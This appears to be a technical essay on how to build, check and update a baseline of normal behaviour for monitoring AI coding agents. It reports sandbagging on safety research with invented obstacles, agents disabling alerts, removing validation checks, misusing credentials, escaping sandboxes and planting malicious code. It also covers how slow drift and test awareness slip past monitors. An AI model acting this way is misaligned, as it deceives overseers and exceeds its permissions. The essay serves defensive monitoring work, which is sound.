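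GPT-6 Astra's work on safety research shows why the reference needs both a written standard and observed behaviour. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

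The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, said there was no evidence that the model was being strategic and suggested that it found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly.

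A reviewer reading one of these runs might see only mediocre work, because the gap appears when somebody compares many runs. Calling the gap a fault takes a standard as well as the comparison, in this case that a model should either do the research as well as it can or say openly that it won't.

The software company could combine the two in the same way. Its engineers might notice a group of runs in which the coding agent closes bug reports without trying to reproduce the bug. If they decide this is unacceptable, they can add a rule against it to the reviewer's instructions. They can then check the 30,000 runs from the first month against the rule and remove from the reference any that break it.

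## How can a reference be checked before it is trusted?

After the company removes every run that breaks a known rule, it still doesn't know how many bad runs remain in its reference. Reading all 30,000 runs at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Reading a random sample takes far less time and can put an upper limit on the share of bad runs, if the reviewers can recognise them.

### Reviewing a random sample

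Suppose a share p of the runs in the reference are bad. A run picked at random is acceptable with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n such runs are all acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the reviewers find no fault in n runs, p is probably small, because a large p would make that result unlikely. For 95% confidence, the company looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

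(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the reviewers read 3,000 random runs and find nothing wrong, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The reference could still contain about 30 bad runs, and the coding agent could still produce one a day. The review would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time.

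If the reviewers find one bad run, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which is 0.16% here. Deleting that run doesn't bring the bound back to 0.1%, because it doesn't change the 27,000 runs that nobody read.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only a share s of bad runs, a random run looks bad to them with probability ps. A clean sample then limits ps to 3/n, so the bound on p itself is

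p ≈ 3/(ns)

If reviewers notice 60% of faults and find none in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the fault rate is 3/(3,000 × 0.6), or about 0.17%. At that rate, the reference could contain up to 50 bad runs. To bring the bound back to 0.1%, the reviewers would have to read 5,000 runs without finding a fault.

A company worried mainly about the cap on detection can stop checking much sooner. With a 1% alert threshold, the cap applies only if more than 1% of the reference is bad. At s = 60%, reading 500 runs and finding no bad ones is enough to rule that out, and one person could do it in about a week.

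### Faults that the bound doesn't cover

The value of s depends on the kind of fault. If reviewers don't recognise a fault, s is zero for that fault and there is no bound, however many runs they read. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to recognise a fault when it described the search through a project's version history as routine.

GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research would also be hard to spot in a sample. The OpenAI comments that thezvi quotes suggest that the model's reasoning usually contained no warning sign beyond a brief ethical doubt. The problem had not appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol, so reviewers who learned their job on that model would have had no reason to look for it.

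A bound on the whole reference can also be too optimistic for one part of it. If 1% of the coding agent's runs change payment code, a sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are clean, as many as one in ten payment changes could be bad. The company can fix this by reading all 300 payment changes in the reference, which takes 25 hours.

A clean sample can't show how an agent would act in a situation that never arose. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that a user had told not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and turned off security alerts. If no user gave the coding agent a similar instruction in its first month, a clean sample from that month doesn't show the company how the agent would respond to one.

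### Seeding known faults

To measure s, the company can seed the candidate reference with runs it knows are bad and count how many the checks find. An engineer might take 50 honest runs, alter each so that the agent weakens a test, and shuffle them among the 3,000 runs in the sample. The reviewers don't know which runs are seeds or how many there are. Afterwards the company compares their findings with the engineer's list and removes every seed.

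If the reviewers find 30 of the 50 seeds, the estimate of s is 60%. With so few seeds, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, and using 46% would raise the bound to about 0.22%.

Seeds also help estimate how many real faults the sample contains. If the reviewers find six bad runs that nobody planted, and they notice 60% of faults, the sample probably contained about ten. That suggests 0.33% of the reference is bad, or about 100 runs.

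Testing a reviewer on a separate set of known cases gives a similar estimate, but seeding checks the whole procedure as the company runs it, including reviewers who are tired after dozens of runs that day. Seeding can also check cleaning software. If the software deletes only 5 of the 50 seeds, the company shouldn't rely on it to remove weakened tests.

Cleaning software that deletes 50 scattered seeds might still leave 1,500 similar bad runs in place, so a good test result can mislead. To find out how well the software handles a fault in 5% of runs, the company would have to seed a fault at about that rate.

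Seeded faults also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. UK AISI used a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations. It estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had identified by hand, but still treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. People probably find the more obvious cheating first, so a monitor may do better on these examples than on cheating that nobody has found.

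An estimate of s can also go out of date when the model changes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AISI experiment in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

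AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected. A company that moves its coding agent to a new model should therefore make new seeds from that model's runs.

### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and see whether investigators find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an exercise with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

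The planted fault involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents that presented the errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it never to admit to having this objective.

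Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could examine a representative sample of the training data succeeded. The fourth had no access to the data and failed.

The teams' methods included these:

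| Method | What the team observed |
|---|---|
| Chatting with the model and listing odd answers | Many odd answers |
| Asking the model to rate its own character | A score of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy |
| Starting the model's answer with text that looked like private notes | Occasional signs that it was avoiding any mention of reward models |
| Reading internal features with a sparse autoencoder | Links between the odd answers and training data about reward-model errors |

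A single researcher on the best-performing team found the relevant training documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. Once a team had found the documents, it could read the list of errors in them or ask the model for everything it knew about those errors.

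Anthropic later found the same documents with a much simpler method, which was to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence. The internal features were more useful when the investigation started from a strange recipe. A text search for that recipe found only other recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote it were about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate to the recipe.

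The fourth team's failure is the most relevant result for a company checking a reference. A company that rents its model can question it but can't see the training data, and may not even know that there is something to find. Its reviewers would probably also accept most of the 52 behaviours, because a needless ingredient in one recipe looks like poor taste. However, Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and adds that real faults may not trace back to a small set of documents. If they don't, access to the data would help less than it did here.

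### Audits by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of this investigation. The AuditBench investigator found the planted fault in 58% of attempts when using its best tool. That rate makes it possible to estimate how strongly a clean audit suggests that a reference has no fault.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a hidden fault of this kind. The auditor misses 42% of such faults and, to keep the example simple, never reports a fault in a clean model. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a fault is

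(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) = 9.5%

The audit has roughly halved the risk. At the 22.2% success rate on the hardest models, a clean audit would lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to 16%. Repeating the audit would help less than expected, because an auditor that has missed a well-hidden fault once is likely to miss it again.

OpenAI gives its auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, tried to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. This list doesn't show what share of all faults the agents find, but the software company could add these faults to its reviewers' instructions and search its reference for them.

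### When the model suspects a test

Reading old runs can't change what the agent did in them, but an audit or a prepared test puts the model in a new situation, which it may recognise as an evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技 reported that in AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

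In the worst case, a model misbehaves in live work but behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, which would ruin a reference made from test runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of 3,000 test runs, only the other 120 show how it would behave in live work. With reviewers who notice 60% of faults, the upper bound on the rate of bad runs becomes 3/(120 × 0.6), or 4.2%. The coding agent could then produce up to 42 bad runs a day, compared with fewer than two in the original calculation.

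The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test, decide that it isn't, and carry on. It can also be sure that it is in a test and still act as it would have anyway.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more meant the evidence connected the awareness to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema adds that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it would in real use, or by how much.

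A model that suspects a test may be more careful, or it may take risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by people outside the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving the code.

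Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning shows it believes it is in a simulation.

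Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

### Comparing tests with real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised OpenAI Codex records. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. The models also mentioned being evaluated more often in the test (57.0% to 83.7% of cases) than in real use (4.6% to 23.5%).

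A model's interpretation of the test's purpose mattered most. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it mistook it for a test of resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

Suppose the coding agent opens a file that begins with a warning not to edit it without approval from the payments team. The agent should stop and ask, but if it thinks somebody is testing its resistance to hidden instructions, it may mistake the warning for an attack, ignore it and edit the file.

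Harder cases might have produced both wrong guesses and failures, so those success rates alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Performance rose substantially when the models were told the correct objective and fell substantially when they were told an incorrect one.

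This result weakens the worst-case calculation above, which assumed that suspicion alone makes a model behave well, but it doesn't make test runs a good source for a reference. A reference made from this test would contain far more ignored warnings than the agents' real work did, so a monitor might treat ignoring warnings as ordinary. The study covers only six models and one kind of test, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones, so another test could instead make models look better behaved than they are in real work.

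Counting how often a model mentions being tested may also miss cases where it recognises a test without saying so. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes work on Anthropic's Mythos in which researchers examined the model's internal activity and found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

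### Using records of real work

One option is to build the reference from real deployment records. The Codex figures support this, since models mentioned evaluation far less often in real use. These records also contain the tasks, tools and users that will appear in the data the monitor later processes.

Replaying real work in a simulation does not exactly reproduce the original conditions. Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that a model can detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses even when the conversation is real. More capable models detect more of these flaws, so a simulation that is realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next.

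Live records have weaknesses too. In the Codex study, one model still mentioned evaluation in nearly a quarter of real cases. Live records are also unlabelled, so the company still needs reviewers and seeds to find out how clean they are.

The company also has to keep the collection itself from changing the coding agent's behaviour. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, as 凤凰网科技 reported. Announcing a month of recording could change the agent's reasoning, so the company should always record every run and choose the sample afterwards.

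A newly released model has no live record, so the company has to let it do some real work before the reference exists. During that time, the company can limit the model's permissions and have people review more of its runs. Tests are still worth running beforehand, because the company can't wait for a dangerous situation to arise naturally.

The company can therefore use test runs to decide what to look for, without including them in the reference. If an audit finds that the coding agent deletes validation checks that block its progress, reviewers can search the 30,000 live runs for the same behaviour. They may find 200 runs with deleted checks and remove those runs. If they find none, they should also count how often a validation check blocked the agent. If this happened 3,000 times without a deletion, the company can put an upper bound of 0.1% on how often the agent deletes such checks.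 If it happened only three times, the absence of deletions is very weak evidence.

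## How should the reference respond when tasks and deployments change?

Even a carefully checked reference describes only the work the agent was doing when the company collected the reference. When the work changes, the agent's average behaviour changes too, even if it handles every kind of task exactly as before. The company has to separate that effect from a change in how the agent handles tasks.

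### Changes in the mix of tasks

The overall rate of an action is an average over the kinds of task, weighted by how common each kind is:

P(action) = Σ P(task) × P(action given task)

Suppose the software company has a second agent, an assistant that staff ask for help with documentation or programming. It writes to files in 10% of documentation runs and 40% of programming runs. When programming makes up 30% of the work, the overall rate is

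0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

If programming grows to 70% of the work, the rate becomes

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%

The assistant's conduct hasn't changed, but at 1,000 runs a day, the number of runs that write to files rises from 190 to 310. Chance normally moves it by only about 12. A monitor that tracks the overall rate would raise an alert, and whoever investigated it would find nothing wrong.

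To avoid this, the company can keep a separate rate for each kind of task. Write w and r for a task's old share of the work and the old rate of the action on it, and w′ and r′ for the new ones. The change in the overall rate then splits into two parts:

Σ(w′ − w)r + Σw′(r′ − r)

The first part comes from the change in the mix of tasks and the second from a change in behaviour. If the assistant's overall rate had risen to 36%, the change in mix would account for 12 points of the 17-point rise, and somebody should look into the other 5.

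A change in the task mix can also hide a change in behaviour. If programming later falls back to 30% of the work, the overall rate should return to 19%. If it stays at 31%, it will look steady, but the assistant may now be writing to files in 27% of documentation runs instead of 10%.

The split works only if the company sorts runs by what the user asked for. If it sorts them by what the agent did, a documentation run in which the agent rewrites code without permission may end up in the programming group, where it looks ordinary. Tasks can also become harder within a group, and the formula would count any resulting difference as a change in behaviour.

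### How finely to divide the reference

Separate references also account for agents behaving less predictably on some tasks than on others. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models attempt 19 tasks ten times each. The details that a model passed to its tools scored 0.72 out of 1 for consistency between attempts when requests were clear, and 0.52 when they were deliberately vague. With a single alert threshold, vague requests would probably produce more than their share of false alarms. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) likewise found that the stability of results depends on task complexity and model capability.

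However, every division leaves fewer runs in each group. If the company divides the coding agent's 30,000 runs evenly among 30 kinds of task, each kind has 1,000. A threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate could then plausibly give a rate from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 300 kinds, each has only 100 runs, so the threshold depends on the single highest score and the actual rate could be from almost zero to 3.6%.

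Splitting the reference into groups can also concentrate contamination. In the earlier example, the agent rewrote tests in 50 of its 1,000 daily runs, and a 1% threshold could catch at most 10 of them. If all 50 belong to a group of 100 daily bug fixes, half of that group's reference consists of runs with rewritten tests. A separate 1% threshold for the group raises about one alert a day, so the monitor can catch only about one of the 50.

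A compromise is to combine a group's own rate with the rate for all runs, and to trust the group more as it grows:

r = (n × r_group + k × r_all) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of runs in the group, and k sets how much weight the overall rate gets. Suppose the coding agent installs new packages in 5% of all runs but in 6 of its first 20 database migrations (30%). With k = 20, the estimate for migrations is 17.5%. After 200 migrations at the same 30% rate, it rises to about 28%. The more the kinds of task really differ, the smaller k should be.

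### Testing a new model or prompt

A company often deploys a new model or prompt while its tasks are also changing, so it is hard to tell from live runs which change caused a difference in behaviour. The company can remove the effect of the changing tasks by running the old and new versions on the same fixed tasks.

*AgentAssay* (2026) illustrates the need with a customer support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday. By Wednesday, the provider has silently updated the model and accuracy has fallen to 71%, which the team learns only from complaints. Almost any test would catch a 22-point drop. To detect smaller changes, the team has to run both versions several times to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

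Suppose it gives each version of the coding agent the same 200 tasks five times and counts the runs that skip the full test suite:

| Version | Runs that skip the full suite, in each pass | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 11, 14, 12, 9, 14 | 12 |
| New | 19, 22, 17, 21, 21 | 20 |

The standard deviations s between passes are 2.1 and 2.0, and with five passes each, the standard error of the difference is

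√(s²_old/5 + s²_new/5) ≈ 1.3

The difference of 8 is about six times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The old version alone produced counts of both 9 and 14 in different runs. If the company had run each version only once and counted 9 for the old and 14 for the new, the apparent rise of more than half could have been ordinary variation between runs.

The old version should run again alongside the new one, because its stored results may come from different conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only the configuration of the computing infrastructure can change an agent's score by several percentage points.

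The company also has to detect when a rented model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test of whether the model is still the one recorded at the start. The change might be further training, a new system prompt or quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly asked a model for a single token and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible tokens. This could detect a single step of fine-tuning and cost a thousandth as much as existing methods. It can't show whether the change matters, but it is cheap enough to run all the time, and the company can use it to decide when to repeat the fixed tasks.

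### How much repeated runs vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collecting 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two agent frameworks. They made ten passes through all the problems with each set-up. The best and worst passes for each set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

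Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched one file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

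Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many passes a reliable comparison takes. Their figures match the standard formula

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

where n is the number of passes for each version, σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the change to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With their median σ of 1.5 points, a change of two points takes 9 passes per version, or 4,500 runs. A change of one point takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs, which is as much work as the coding agent does in 18 days.

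Newer models are not obviously steadier. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which covers agents that use tools and images, measured a standard deviation over three passes of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When a language model judged the same recorded runs three times, its verdicts varied by 0.95 and 0.79 points, so the company should measure its reviewer's variation as well as the agent's.

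These averages can hide large swings on single tasks. On an expense claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another. A Doubao model's scores were consistent but low, at 0.10 on all three attempts.

Success rates also say little about how an agent behaves, so Yagubyan compared the order in which agents called their tools. For two runs, the similarity is

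1 − (edit distance / length of the longer run)

where the edit distance is the number of calls that somebody would have to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into the other. A run that reads, edits, tests and submits has a similarity of 0.75 to one that reads, edits and submits. Over all pairs of attempts at the same task, the average was 0.87. The arguments, meaning the details passed to each tool, matched at only 0.69, and fewer than 5% of final answers were identical. Question-answering agents vary too: Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in every ten identical runs.

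A monitor that compared wording would therefore flag almost everything. Yagubyan found that variation in tool order correlated with failure but variation in arguments did not, and called the variation in arguments benign. It is benign for completing the task, but ignoring it would be risky for a monitor meant to catch misbehaviour. If an agent emails a customer file to a stranger, the tool order may be normal and only the address wrong.

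Some checks avoid the problem because they should hold in every run, however the agent does the task. For the coding agent, one might be that it reports every change to an existing test. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends building on such checks but notes that no comprehensive framework yet handles random variation across prompts, models, tools and memory.

### Does an agent drift when nobody changes it?

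The company could repeat its fixed tasks every month even if it has changed nothing. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) argues that agents working together gradually degrade as their histories fill with irrelevant material and their own earlier outputs become new inputs. Rath reports that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that the task success rate falls from 87.3% to 50.6%.

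All of these figures come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, and the simulation's settings determined which answers counted as correct. The paper's discussion of limitations refers to data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months, which could suggest that someone observed real agents for that long. The results show what would happen if agents degraded as the simulation assumes, so the company can't use them to predict whether its own agents will drift, or how fast.

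The proposed stability index combines twelve quantities, one of which compares how often agents use each tool in successive periods. The assistant's move from documentation to programming would therefore lower the index even if its conduct stayed the same. The index also uses each workflow's first 20 interactions as its reference, which can miss normal behaviour. An action that normally occurs in 10% of interactions has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20.

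The proposed mechanism is still plausible, and the company can test it by giving the same tasks, several times each, to a freshly started agent and to one with months of accumulated history, then comparing the results.

### When a deployment has no history

A new deployment has no past runs to compare with, and many security teams seem to struggle to define normal behaviour even for agents they already have. In a November 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security software, 46% of respondents said they were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents. The survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew.

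The vendor benefits if companies worry about this, and respondents rated themselves. The answers are also oddly divided. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective, which leaves only about one in seven in between. Respondents may have had different ideas of what an adequate reference is. The survey is reasonable evidence that many teams find the task hard, but it doesn't measure how well their monitors work.

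Some difficulties are practical. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, and said a team might see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it. Patricia Titus, who works for Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies often lack an inventory of their agents. She advised them to give each agent an owner who defines what is normal for it.

The reference for a new agent can also come from similar agents, as Sharif (2026) proposes in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*. This is an internet-draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. It has no formal standing and was set to expire on 17 October 2026.

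Sharif defines a peer group as agents with a common purpose, deployment, framework or role. A recognised authority signs the list of members, so an agent can't claim to belong to a group with a looser reference. The monitor compares each action with the peer group and with the agent's own behaviour over the past 24 hours and the past 90 days. A new agent has neither history. The draft sets no separate rule for its first days, but the monitor could rely mostly on the peer group during that time.

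The formula for combining a group's rate with the overall rate works here too. Suppose the company's existing coding agents contact outside servers in 4% of runs, and a new one for the payments team does so in 3 of its first 10. If the existing agents' rate counts as much as 50 of the new agent's own runs, the combined estimate is (3 + 2)/60, or about 8%. After 450 runs at the same 30% rate, the estimate is 27%. Someone has to check that the new agent's connections are legitimate, such as calls to a payment provider's test server, because the new reference will treat them as normal either way.

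The peers were a poor guide here because the payments agent does different work. Agents with different tools or permissions are poor guides for the same reason. Peers that run the same model may share its faults, and an update from the provider may change them all on the same day. In either case, the new agent would still look normal beside them.

Sharif's draft requires a signed record whenever somebody deploys code or changes a model or dependency. An abrupt shift in behaviour without a record raises an alert. The record shows that the change was authorised, but the company still has to test whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

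### Taking a detector to a new setting

The draft also allows an agent to keep its reference when it moves to a new environment. Evidence from a related kind of detector suggests that this may work badly. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on labelled examples of hijacked and ordinary runs. Like reference-based monitors, these detectors encounter tools and tasks that were missing from the data used to build them, although they don't measure distance from a reference of good runs.

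The training data came from AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs that is unrelated to Rath's paper. The team fixed each alert threshold during training, then hid the names of some tools during the test to simulate an agent starting to use new ones. The table compares the results when all the tools were familiar and when none were.

| What the detector uses | AUROC, all familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False alarm rate, all familiar | False alarm rate, none familiar |
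|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as run length | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| General behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| General behaviour and tool order | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The detector that performed best on familiar tools performed worst on unfamiliar ones. Adding tool counts to general behaviour no longer helped when about half of the tool calls involved new tools. This was mainly because the training data contained no unknown tools, so the detectors' responses to them were more or less arbitrary. When the team also hid some tool names during training, the third detector's false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%, but its AUROC still fell to 0.794.

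Resetting the threshold helped only partly. When the team withheld a whole field of work, such as medicine or banking, the second detector flagged 50% to 72% of acceptable runs. A new threshold based on 200 unlabelled runs from that field reduced this to between 22% and 31%. After the same adjustment, the third detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks, assuming 2% of runs were attacks. A new threshold can't correct a bad ranking because it doesn't change the order in which a detector ranks runs.

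Every detector trained on AgentDrift was close to guessing on AgentDojo, a second benchmark with mostly different tools, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. Detectors of the same designs scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. The highest of those scores is weak evidence that the detector learned how a hijacked agent behaves, because five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the ordinary ones. A detector could do very well by recognising those phrases alone.

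Abbasi and colleagues tested only one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and the benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which difference caused the failure. But the company would face several such differences at once if it bought a detector trained on another firm's agents.

AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that the team did not train on either benchmark, did much better. It uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, so it needs no history of the agent. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, though Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated these scores.

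The monitor's false alarm rate still depended heavily on the setting. With Claude, the monitor flagged 3.8% of ordinary runs on AgentDojo and 31% of acceptable runs on AgentDrift. If 20 of the coding agent's 1,000 daily runs were hijacked, the first rate would mean about 37 false alarms a day and the second more than 300. The company can see which rate is closer to its own by running the monitor on a few hundred of its reviewed runs before anyone has to answer the alerts.

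## What happens when the reference is updated from recent behaviour?

If an agent's work keeps changing, the company may not have time to collect and check a new reference after every change. It can instead have the monitor update the reference automatically from recent runs. This rolling reference adapts to new tasks, but it can also adapt to deterioration in the agent's behaviour.

### How a rolling reference follows a decline

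Suppose the software company tracks how many tests its coding agent runs before submitting a change. The weekly average starts at 40 and normally varies with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor raises an alert if a week's average is more than 3 standard deviations from the reference.

After each week, the monitor updates the reference m with that week's figure x:

m_new = (1 − λ)m_old + λx

The updated reference is an exponentially weighted mean, in which the update rate λ is the weight of the newest week. With λ = 0.1, the newest week counts for 10%, the week before for 9% and the one before that for 8.1%. After a year, the original reference, which the company may have spent weeks checking, counts for only 0.4%.

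Now let the agent's behaviour move by δ every week, and write g for the gap between a week's figure and the reference just before the update. The update closes a share λ of the gap, and the next week's movement adds δ:

g_next = (1 − λ)g + δ

The gap stops growing when the update closes as much as the drift adds. At that point λg = δ, so

g = δ/λ

If the agent runs 0.2 fewer tests each week, the gap levels off at 0.2/0.1 = 2 standard deviations:

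| Week | Tests per change | Rolling reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 36.8 | 38.4 | 1.6 |
| 52 | 29.6 | 31.6 | 2.0 |

Without random variation, the monitor would never raise an alert, even though the agent's behaviour has moved 10.4 standard deviations in a year. With the reference frozen at 40, it would raise an alert in week 16, when the figure first falls below 37.

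Real figures vary from week to week, so once the gap is 2, about one week in six would cross the threshold by chance. Reviewers would then see a figure slightly more than 3 standard deviations below the reference, rather than the full decline of 10, and the next week's figure would probably be back within the threshold. With a slower decline of 0.05 standard deviations a week, the gap is only 0.5, and an alert would come about once in two and a half years.

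The monitor becomes quieter still if it also re-estimates the standard deviation from recent weeks, because the decline makes those weeks look more variable. With the same weights, the estimated variance settles at

1 + δ²(1 − λ)/λ²

which is 4.6 here, for a standard deviation of about 2.1. An alert would then need a gap of 6.4 tests, and the actual gap is 2. Under this rule, even a much faster steady decline would eventually stop causing alerts, because the gap settles at no more than about 1.05 of the re-estimated standard deviations. Kloft and Laskov, who analysed updates of this kind, kept their alert threshold fixed, partly because re-estimating it would let new data shift the threshold as well.

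### Decline without intent

The calculation is the same whatever causes the decline. For example, the coding agent might keep notes from earlier tasks, and these might gradually fill with quick fixes that needed few tests. Rath points out that this kind of drift requires no retraining. A company that checks only whether the provider has changed the model would miss it.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that unfolds over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but warns that this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the coding agent carried one memory through all its runs, it would reach 1,000 interactions in a day.

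The change doesn't even need a direction. If behaviour wanders randomly, with a typical weekly step of q, the typical gap from a rolling reference settles at

q / √(λ(2 − λ))

while the typical distance from the starting point keeps growing as q√t, where t is the number of weeks. With q = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the gap stays around 1.1 standard deviations. The distance from the start is typically 3.6 after one year and 7.2 after four.

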